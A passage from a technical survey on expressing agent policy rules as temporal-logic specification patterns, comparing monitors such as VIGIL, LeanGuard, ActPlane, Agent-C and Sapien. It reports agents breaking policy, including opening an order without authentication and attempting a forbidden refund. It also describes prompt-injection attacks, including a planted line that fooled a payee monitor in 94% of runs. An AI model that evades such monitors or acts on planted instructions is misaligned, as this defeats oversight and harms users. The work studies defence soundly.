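Checking the rules in the 16% share requires a record of earlier events. At least one such rule appears in 81% of the projects, so a checker that doesn't keep this record would be unable to check every rule in most projects.

The true share of rules about order is probably higher, because each policy was counted only in the first group it fitted. "Always explain your reasoning before changes" is a precedence rule but was counted as a communication rule. "Do not update dependencies without approval" was counted as a single-event rule, although the approval has to come before the update. In the retail policy, at least 17 of 37 rules (46%) depend on earlier steps. The difference is partly due to how the rules were counted, but a shop also has more reason than a software project to make its agent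 ask the customer before acting.

Zheng and colleagues describe four recurring kinds of rule in the cross-event group. Each has a natural counterpart in the catalogue:

- **Temporal ordering**, such as running tests before committing, is precedence.
- **Cross-file consistency**, such as updating the documentation when behaviour changes, is response.
- **Multi-step workflows**, such as release checklists, are chains.
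- **Conditional triggers**, such as updating a software kit after changing its specification, are also response.

Response is therefore more common here than in the retail policy, at least as a kind of rule. The group also includes rules about where data goes, such as "Data read from .env must not reach the network." This rule resembles absence after an event, but it forbids only sending that data, while plain absence would forbid all network use once the agent had read the file.

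We can't calculate a match rate from these counterparts, because the study gives no count for each kind. Even when a rule has an obvious pattern, the details may be hard to fill in. For example, "the full test suite" means a different command in each project, and 95% of the cross-event policies depended on such details of the project or the current task.

### Forms in the new policy languages

Designers of policy languages for agents also had to decide which kinds of rule people need. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that others can install. The paper cites the precedence, response and absence patterns and offers six temporal forms. LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues, has three operators that refer to past events. ActPlane, the enforcement system that Zheng and colleagues built after their survey, uses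 the words "unless after" to attach a condition to a forbidden operation.

| Form | Meaning | Closest form in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL `abs` | An event never happens | Absence |
| VIGIL `prec` | An event needs an earlier one | Precedence |
| VIGIL `resp` | An event needs a later one | Response |
| VIGIL `bresp` | The response comes within a set number of events | Response, with an added limit |
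| VIGIL `rslv` | The last event of a kind ends up resolved | Response |
| VIGIL `until` | After a trigger, a bad event may not happen until a resolving one | Absence, after-until |
| LeanGuard `ONCE` | A matching event happened earlier | Precedence |
| LeanGuard `PREVIOUS` | The condition held at the preceding relevant event | DECLARE's chain precedence |
| LeanGuard `SINCE` | A condition has held ever since an earlier event | Precedence that other events can cancel |
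| ActPlane `unless after … since` | A required event happened after the latest change | Precedence that a change cancels |

In VIGIL, the stop rule is `until(stop, resume, delete)`. Despite its name, `until` doesn't require that a `resume` ever occur. Combined with `prec`, it also expresses alternate precedence. `prec(pay, yes)` requires a `yes` before the first payment, and `until(pay, yes, pay)` requires a new `yes` between payments.

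The form `rslv` is equivalent to the catalogue's plain response pattern. Li and colleagues designed it for rules that judge only the final delivered state. Suppose a rule lets an agent run the tests, see them fail, fix the code and run them again, as long as the tests pass in the end. VIGIL's `resp` requires a strictly later event, so even a passing test would need another passing test after it. `rslv` lets a passing test count as its own response, and so does the catalogue's formula `G(test → F passed)`, because F includes the present step. On a finite trace, `rslv` and this formula both hold exactly when the last `test` has a `passed` at the same step or later.

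VIGIL has no named form for existence, bounded existence or chains. A general fallback covers some of these gaps by combining conditions on earlier and later events. For instance, "at most one refund" becomes "never a refund with another refund after it". VIGIL also reports any clause it can't connect to events in the recorded run, which helps catch rules that pass only because they contain a wrong event name.

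In tests on 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its reports were correct. These figures measure detection, not the share of real requirements that the six forms cover.

LeanGuard's operators suit a gate that checks each tool call before it runs, because each rule belongs to a tool call and depends only on past events. Precedence needs `ONCE`, and a limit of one use needs its negation. The response and existence patterns are missing because they concern events that haven't happened yet.

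LeanGuard uses "scope" differently, to select events that share a user, conversation or resource, so "the previous observation of this order" skips events about other orders. This meaning is more useful for the retail policy, because only one rule in the classification has a catalogue scope other than global, while 14 need matching values.

Sankar and colleagues wrote 17 retail rules for the part of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. One rule permits the shop's tools and another checks the form of their arguments, leaving 15 requirements. One of these requires the agent to have read an order's status, and it covers all four actions that the classification above counts separately. Sankar and colleagues call their limit of one modification stricter than the policy, but the policy also allows only one call per order to the "exchange or modify order tools". The policy's limit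 seems to include address changes.

In tests on retail, airline and telecom tasks, LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls by agents. Of these, 411 lacked a required earlier event or came in the wrong order, although 164 of them failed only because of two rules stricter than the benchmark's. Another category includes 338 attempted changes without the customer's confirmation, which are also precedence failures. Such failures are thus common among agents' mistakes, and precedence rules are also common in the retail policy.

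ActPlane's condition expresses a requirement that plain precedence misses. One of its rules, for a project in the Go language, stops the agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last change to a source file. With `test` for a passing test run, it amounts to:

```
G(commit → (¬write S test))
```

This has the same form as the confirmation rule with a list of cancelling events, except that a new `write` cancels an old test result. Plain precedence would accept both `write, test, commit` and `test, write, commit`, but only the first is acceptable. In GPT-5.5's translations, 28% of the 607 policies that ActPlane can enforce used such a condition.

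The same condition can turn a response rule into a check at a later call. One project requires the agent to run a code generator after changing a schema. ActPlane can't determine how long the agent will wait to do this, so it sends a reminder if the agent tries to commit first.

All 607 translations compiled, most on the first attempt, but a rule that compiles can still miss violations. In a test with 38 of the policies, ActPlane reacted to 77.2% of the 114 traces that contained a violation. The share rose to 94.7% after the translating model revised its rules once using the missed cases. The language could therefore express most of what the original translations had missed.

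Response has produced more variants than the other patterns. *Agentproof* (2026), a tool for checking agent workflows, includes DECLARE's alternate response, in which b must follow a before a happens again. It writes this as `a -> F b`, which looks like plain response. The stricter rule is evidently meant to keep one `close` from counting for many `open`s. Agentproof also has a response chain and a response with a limit on the number of steps.

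Nearly all of these languages add a way to match values between steps. VIGIL uses a variable, so that validating one file doesn't count as validating another. ActPlane attaches labels to data and follows them through files and processes. Elkoussy and Perez let a rule range over values in the trace, such as file names, and Anand and colleagues pair their temporal rules with separate constraints on arguments. This agrees with the retail count, in which rules needed value matching more often than any additional temporal pattern.

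### Catalogues in banking and robotics

Researchers have applied the catalogue to new fields before. In *Specification Patterns from Research to Industry*, Bianculli, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012) studied applications built from services that call one another, comparing specifications in published research with those a partner bank had written over a similar period. The established patterns were common in the research but rare in the bank's specifications. Many of the bank's requirements concerned quantities, such as the average response time or the number of requests within a given time.

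This comparison suggests that the 89% may not hold for a company's internal agent rules, which may contain more deadlines, totals and rates. Researchers wrote the τ-bench policy for simulated customers, so it resembles the research half of the comparison. Some signs of this appear in LeanGuard's rules for DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in fields such as finance and medicine. These rules require a confirmation from the last ten minutes for sensitive actions and limit how many calls the agent can make. The project files in the ActPlane study come from real use, but they govern programming, where such limits probably matter less than in a bank.

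Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019) wrote a new catalogue for robotics in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*. They started from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature and derived 22 patterns for mobile robots, such as visiting places in a given order, patrolling them, or avoiding an area. They evaluated the patterns on 441 mission requirements and 1,251 formal specifications.

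Much of the new catalogue's logic is familiar. Visiting a place is existence, avoiding one is absence, and reacting to an event is a form of response. The catalogue mainly gives these forms names and details that suit people who plan robot missions. Patrolling, for example, means visiting the same places repeatedly, which would otherwise take several nested operators to express.

A catalogue for agents could follow the same approach. In the retail policy, the strongest candidate for a new entry is precedence with a matching value, which accounts for 11 of the 37 rules. An example is "check this order before changing it". With this entry, a shop would not have to notice separately for each rule that the order number must match.

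## Agent rules that the patterns cannot express

If the user says yes to an order for 20 dollars, the trace is the same whether the shopping agent then pays 20 dollars or 200:

`show, yes, pay`

The shop wants to accept only the 20-dollar payment, but whether a formula holds depends only on which propositions are true at each step, so every formula over these event names has the same result for both runs. More generally, if two runs produce the same sequence of propositions but only one is acceptable, no pattern or other LTL formula over those propositions can express the rule, whatever the pattern's scope.

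*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pair of runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in content that an agent reads. In both runs, a banking agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number the lookup returned. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email.

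Even when no such pair can be found, a pattern may not fit the rule. For example, the trace of `yes` and `pay` events shows whether payments ever outnumber confirmations, but LTL can express a rule against this only up to a fixed count.

When a pattern doesn't fit, the designer can often keep it and put more information into its propositions. Some rules are easier to state in a richer logic. A few depend on what happened in other runs, so a single trace is not enough to check them.

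### The amount the user agreed to

The 200-dollar payment calls for events that carry their arguments. Let `yes(o, a)` mean that the user approved paying amount a for order o, and let `pay(o, a)` be a payment of that amount for that order. Alternate precedence, which requires a fresh `yes` for every payment, then becomes:

```
for every order o and amount a:
    G(pay(o, a) → Y(¬pay(o, a) S yes(o, a)))
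```

The run `yes(7, 20), pay(7, 20)` satisfies the rule, but `yes(7, 20), pay(7, 200)` violates it because no `yes(7, 200)` came before the payment. The user's message contains neither number, so the software has to take both from the latest `show`.

Logics with variables and "for every" are called first-order. If the designer knows all the values in advance, they can instead write a copy of an ordinary formula for each value. The 1999 survey by Dwyer and colleagues includes a rule that every server requesting registration is eventually registered, and notes that the formula is repeated for each server in the model. Prices can't be listed this way, and Anand and colleagues point out that plain LTL cannot express numeric ranges or arguments with unlimited possible values. Their software fills in the variables as values appear during the run. Elkoussy and Perez expand a rule about "every file"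 into one ordinary formula for each file name in the trace. A finite trace contains finitely many names, so the check always ends.

A designer can also keep the plain pattern and put the comparison inside a proposition. The monitor of Xiao and colleagues can store a value from one event and test whether a later argument equals it. The shop could store the order and amount of the latest approval and define `pay_other` as a payment that does not match them. Adding `G ¬pay_other` to ordinary alternate precedence then catches the 200-dollar payment. This stops working if the user approves orders 7 and 8 before the agent pays for either, because the second approval overwrites the first and the monitor rejects a legitimate payment for order 7. To handle this case, the software would need a table of open approvals, and its code would be harder to read than the rule with variables.

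Kekatos and colleagues measured what variables add, using AgentDojo's recorded banking runs with GPT-4o as the agent. They began with a rule that forbids any financial action without an earlier approval. It flagged 79.2% of the successful attacks, but also 44.0% of the runs without an attack. AgentDojo's user sends one message at the start and never answers a question, so the recordings contain no approvals and the rule amounts to "no financial actions". A second rule had a variable for the payee:

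```
for every payee p:
    G(transfer(p) → (true S known(p)))
```

The rule forbids transfers to anyone who has not appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. It flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless runs, but the improvement also appears in 700 such runs pooled across all the recorded models, where the variable removed 75 false alarms and added none. The rule still flags a legitimate payment to a new payee.

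### Spending limits and deadlines

The trace `pay, pay` doesn't show whether an agent followed the rule "Spend at most 100 dollars in one run", because the payments could be 30 and 40 dollars or 60 and 70. Xiao and colleagues solve this by keeping running totals outside the formula and comparing them with a limit, so the formula receives only "true" or "false". If `over` means a payment that brings the total above 100 dollars, the rule is the absence pattern `G ¬over`. Whoever writes the code for `over` has to decide whether a refund lowers the total and whether a failed payment counts.

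*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, discusses a harder case, a rule that limits the rate of false alarms within a moving window. Past-time LTL cannot add up numbers, so such a rule needs either a finite encoding or a logic with sums and counts. The shop's limit also has a finite encoding. A monitor could have one state for each of the 10,001 whole-cent totals from 0 to 100 dollars, but keeping a running sum is much simpler.

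The 1999 patterns also cannot express time limits, because they cover the order of events but not elapsed time. If a `yes` is valid for ten minutes, the trace `show, yes, pay` is acceptable when the payment follows within a minute but not when it follows the next morning. Konrad and Cheng (2005) analysed timing requirements from several industrial embedded systems and proposed patterns for them in *Real-time specification patterns*.

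Vogel, Carwehl and colleagues (2022), in *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time System Verification with UPPAAL*, explain such patterns with a set of medical sensors worn by a patient. If a sensor reports high risk, the system must detect an emergency within 250 milliseconds. This is the response pattern with a time limit on F, and the ten-minute rule puts a similar limit on an operator that looks back:

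```
G(high_risk → F≤250ms emergency)
G(pay → O≤10min yes)
```

The operator O ("once") is true if its operand holds now or held earlier. A later catalogue that merged several others has 18 patterns without time limits and 19 real-time patterns. With five scopes each, that makes 185 variants. Vogel and colleagues found that UPPAAL, a widely used model checker for real-time systems, can express only four of them directly. They wrote a generator that turns the others into small automata, which monitor the model during the check.

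Kekatos and colleagues tested timed rules with MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order logic with time. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, the monitor accepted a data export 12 hours after consent, rejected one after 48 hours, and accepted one 10 hours after renewed consent. They wrote the test logs themselves because none of the three attack benchmarks they examined records timestamps. The test therefore shows that the logic can express such rules, but does not measure how well they work on real agents.

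A deadline also lets a monitor conclude that a response rule has been violated. Under "show the order within one minute of every payment", if the agent hasn't shown the order a minute after a payment, the rule has definitely been violated. This makes it a safety property, unlike plain response. A gate still can't enforce it, because the violation occurs when time runs out, with no call for the gate to refuse. The monitor needs a timer, or it will detect the missed deadline only when the next event arrives.

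### Agent-C's authentication and refund rules

Some rules depend on facts that never appear in the trace or appear too late. Kamath and colleagues give two examples from τ-bench's retail policy, which they formalised for their system Agent-C.

For reading an order, the authentication rule is a precedence rule: before `get_order_details`, the agent must have called `find_user_id_by_email`. Three conditions come with it:

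- The lookup returned a user and not an error message.
- The shop's database lists that user as the owner of the order.
- The order exists.

The first condition concerns the output of an earlier call. The second compares that output with the database, and the third concerns the database alone. Leaving out the third condition, the rule can be written with variables:

```
for every order o and user u:
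    G((read_order(o) ∧ owner(o, u)) → Y(true S found(u)))
```

Here `found(u)` means that a lookup returned user u. Without the conditions, a customer could prove her own identity and then have the agent open somebody else's order, and the event names would be the same as in a legitimate run. The order's owner doesn't appear in the trace until the agent has read the order and seen the private data. A gate therefore has to look up the owner in the database before the agent opens the order. In Agent-C, tool developers supply small read-only functions that query the database, and Agent-C calls them just before each tool call.

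In one test, a customer asked to return a camera. The agent opened her order without any lookup and disclosed its details, even though DynaGuard, a language model that checks agents against policies, was guarding the agent. The plain precedence pattern would have prevented this. The extra conditions matter when an authenticated person asks about someone else's order.

The refund rule sets conditions on the refund but doesn't require an earlier event. A refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Agent-C allows the return call only if the database lists the proposed method as the one used for the order or the method's name contains "gift_card". In the catalogue's terms, this is an absence rule, "no refund to a forbidden method", whose proposition includes a database query. In another test, a customer insisted on a refund to PayPal for an order paid by credit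 card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

The condition that Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation is looser than the policy. It accepts any method with "gift_card" in its name, even a card that doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, unless the refund tool rejects it.

A database query also describes only one moment. If an order is still pending when the gate queries the database, but the warehouse ships it a second later, the agent cancels an order that has already left. A tool that checks the status and cancels the order in a single database transaction avoids this.

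### What a text means

The patterns alone cannot express the rule "the summary emailed to Alice must be faithful to the notes", because a faithful summary and a false one produce the same trace, `read_notes, send_email`. Recording both texts in full does not solve this, because a person or a program still has to judge what they mean. The smallest fix is to add a classifier that reads the texts and marks an email with a false summary as `unfaithful`. The rule can then be written as `G ¬unfaithful`, an ordinary absence rule.

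Kekatos and colleagues tested how well rules about tool calls detect unsafe behaviour without such a classifier. They used R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe. In most of the unsafe records, the problem lies in the meaning of the content, such as leaked private information or bad advice. Five general rules about risky calls flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so a flag is only weak evidence that a record is unsafe.

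Code can sometimes check part of a requirement on a text. Elkoussy and Perez require that every identifier, file path and number in an answer from their agent, which answers questions about code, must have appeared in the output of some tool. The software finds these items by their form, so the check needs no language model. It catches an invented file name but accepts an answer that names the wrong one of two files the agent saw, so the researchers score correctness separately.

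### Sapien

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, combine several of these remedies in a policy engine for general-purpose agents. No company manual covers everything a user might ask such an agent to do, so a language model writes a new policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so instructions planted in emails or web pages don't reach it.

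A Sapien policy is a regular expression over tool calls that can carry data. A dot means "then", and `@` stores a call's arguments and result under a name. For the shopping agent, a policy could look like this:

```
read_order@order . pay(amount=PREDICATE(is_total))
```

The predicate `is_total` is a short Python function that compares the payment amount with the total in the stored order. The policy rejects a payment made before the agent reads the order, and it rejects a 200-dollar payment for a 20-dollar order. It also rejects a refund, a second payment and any other call, because a regular expression lists what the agent may do, while a pattern forbids only what it mentions. An agent that stops halfway does not break any policy, because Sapien checks only that the calls so far are the start of an allowed sequence.

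The example has no `yes`, because Sapien treats the user's original request as permission. For developers who want confirmation for risky actions, Tiffany and colleagues suggest adding a separate policy after Sapien.

Stored data makes monitoring harder. Suppose the user asks the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to answer a question from Bob, and both jobs begin with a search of the inbox. The first search could belong to either job, so Sapien keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored values. When the agent later forwards an email, the condition "this is Acme's invoice" holds in only one of them, and Sapien drops the other. Sapien refuses a call only if no remaining possibility allows it.

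When code can't decide a condition, such as whether an email summarises the notes, a policy can put it to a language model as a yes-or-no question. The model receives only the texts it needs to answer. An instruction hidden in the notes might trick the model into answering yes, but the rest of the policy would still allow only one email, sent to Alice after the agent had read the notes.

Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", leave the details to another document. The first policy then allows the agent only to fetch the list, and the language model writes the rest of the policy from what the list contains. Anyone who can edit the list can influence that part of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user chose to let the list set the tasks.

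The evaluation of Sapien assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and that every question to a language model gets the answer the attacker wants. Depending on the model that wrote them, the policies still ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the tool list ruled out 32%, both with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

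More than four fifths of the attacks that got through on each benchmark depended on meaning, mostly through the contents of files and messages. The evaluation assumed that the yes-or-no questions always fail, so these figures don't measure how well the questions work. With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per task.

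### Calls that run in parallel

A model may request `verify` and `change` in the same response. If the software starts both at once and records `verify` first, the trace `verify, change` satisfies the rule "verify identity before changing an account", even though the change did not wait for the result. An agent that did wait leaves the same trace. Recording the result as a separate event, `verified`, distinguishes the two cases. The trace `verify, change, verified` violates the rule `¬change W verified`, while `verify, verified, change` satisfies it.

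With several agents, there may be no single order of events that suits every rule. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) describes a team of agents that reviews code. One agent runs tests, another looks for security problems, and a third decides whether to merge the new version. The testing agent reports that the tests pass. A later test fails, but the third agent merges while the failure report is still on its way.

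A log sorted by sending time contains `passed, failed, merge` whether the failure report arrived before or after the merge. A rule about the merging agent's conduct should reject the run only if the agent could have known of the failure. A rule about the whole system might reject the run in either case.

Recording when each report arrives is enough if reports come directly and in order. Bollig's logic also handles reports that pass through other agents or overtake one another. It keeps the operators Y and S but applies them to the history of one agent at a time. A new operator, `@`, refers to the latest event of another agent that the deciding agent can know about through any chain of messages. With slightly changed names, the part of the merge rule about tests is:

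```
@Tests.version = version
∧ @Tests((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)
```

The top line requires the known test result to be for the version now proposed for merging. The bottom line requires a pass, with no known failure and no new round of testing since.

To evaluate this, each agent counts the events it knows of from every other agent and keeps the latest values of the formula's parts. It attaches both to every message, and the receiver keeps whichever information is newer. Bollig proved that this method always gives the verdict the definition requires. The merge rule took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

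The logic is new, but a language model could use it with little help. Bollig had GPT-6 Astra write a workflow with a similar condition in three runs, and all three final versions were correct. In one run, the model first put S outside the `@`, so the formula followed the wrong agent's history. Tests generated by the model exposed the mistake.

### Rules about more than one run

A rule that requires equal treatment of equal cases cannot be checked against a single run, even with a complete record of every argument, text and database value. Suppose two customers report the same damage to the same kind of mug, and the agent refunds one and refuses the other. If the policy leaves refunds to the agent's judgment, each run is acceptable on its own. If the shop also requires equal treatment, the refusal breaks that rule because the other customer got a refund, but it would have been acceptable if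 the agent had refused both.

Computer scientists call requirements on sets of runs hyperproperties. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, has variables that stand for whole runs. In simplified notation, the shop's rule is:

```
for all runs r and s:
    same_case(r, s) → (F refund(r) ↔ F refund(s))
```

One unequal pair violates the rule, so no number of equal pairs proves that the agent will always comply. The shop can search its logs for similar cases, but few will match in everything except the customer. Running the agent twice and changing only the customer's name gives a cleaner comparison. Language models may also answer the same request differently between runs, so a single unequal pair could be due to chance. The shop would have to repeat each case many times and compare how often each customer gets a refund.

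A gate can enforce part of the rule by looking up earlier decisions on similar cases and refusing a call that departs from them. The comparison then becomes a database query. But the first decision then binds all later ones, even if it was a mistake.

Privacy rules can also involve comparing runs. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent whose user adds a medical appointment that conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague the medical reason in the title of an email. The trace `list_events, update_event, send_email` would be the same if the email were harmless.

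Doshi and colleagues derive two rules from the example. The first is that after each change, the agent must email every attendee, which is a response rule with a variable for the attendee. The second is that an email must not contain anything private to someone other than its recipient. Taken strictly, the second rule means the appointment must not influence the email, so checking it would require a second run without the appointment.

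They propose labelling data to avoid the second run. Anything derived from private data counts as private, and the software keeps it out of emails to people who aren't allowed to see it. The calendar tool would have to supply the labels, and the software could ask the user when a label is "unsure".

They also mention forbidding emails once the agent has read the calendar, a cruder option that needs no labels. This is the absence pattern with the after scope, `G(list_events → G ¬send_email)`. It prevents the leak, but also the notifications that the response rule requires.

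### What a well-chosen proposition can do

For rules about a single run, misfit comes only from the choice of propositions, as `pay_other`, `over` and `unfaithful` suggest. Let `ok` be true at a step if the run would be acceptable if it ended there. On a finite trace, `G F ok` means that `ok` is true at the last step, so this formula accepts exactly the acceptable runs, whatever the single-run rule. It cannot express equal treatment, because whether a refusal is acceptable depends on another run.

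The formula is also the same for every rule, so it tells a reviewer nothing about what the agent must do. All of the difficulty has moved into the labeller, meaning the code or model that decides whether `ok` is true. The practical question is how much to hide in a proposition, and the answer depends mainly on how much the labeller has to remember:

| Rule about | A pattern with a richer proposition is enough if | A richer logic is clearer if |
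|---|---|---|
| Matching arguments | Only the latest approval counts | Several approvals can be open at once |
| Total spending | One running total covers the run | The limit applies to a moving window |
| Deadlines | The monitor only needs the time of the latest `yes` | Several duties run at once, each with its own deadline |
| Facts in a database | A query just before the call settles the matter | The rule compares the answer with several earlier events |
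| Meaning of text | A classifier can decide from the texts it receives | Never, since the hard part is the judgment |
| Parallel work | One agent waits for recorded results | Reports between agents can arrive out of order |

Errors in the labels can make any formula that uses them give the wrong result. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into classes such as "financial" and "destructive" by looking for keywords in their names. This matched a manual classification for 47 of 54 names. When they applied the same formulas with four different classifications, detection of successful attacks on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%. An early version identified approvals by the letters "ack", which also occur in the names of unrelated Slack tools, so the monitor recorded approvals that nobody had given.

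Sapien's evaluation produced similar errors, although most of its conditions are ordinary code. One condition looked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". Another misnamed an argument, which left the real argument unchecked. Using language models as labellers adds further errors, as the experiments with TRAC showed.

An attacker can also manipulate the labels. Kekatos and colleagues added a line to the text the agent reads that presented the attacker as a known payee. The rule against transfers to unknown payees had flagged 403 of the banking runs with successful attacks, and the added line removed the flag in 94% of them. The researchers then kept the formula but changed the definition of `known` to include only payees whose names were returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. The added line then no longer removed any flags, and the rule caught as many attacks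 as before without more false alarms. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still evade the rule.

The choice of pattern affects how much harm a wrong label can do. A false `yes` permits every later payment under plain precedence but only one under alternate precedence. If the arguments must also match, it permits only one payment of one amount for one order. A `yes` that the labeller misses usually leads only to an extra question. An unreliable label is therefore safest as an additional condition, which is how Sapien uses its questions to a language model, with the `yes` itself based on something harder to misread, such as a button that shows the amount.
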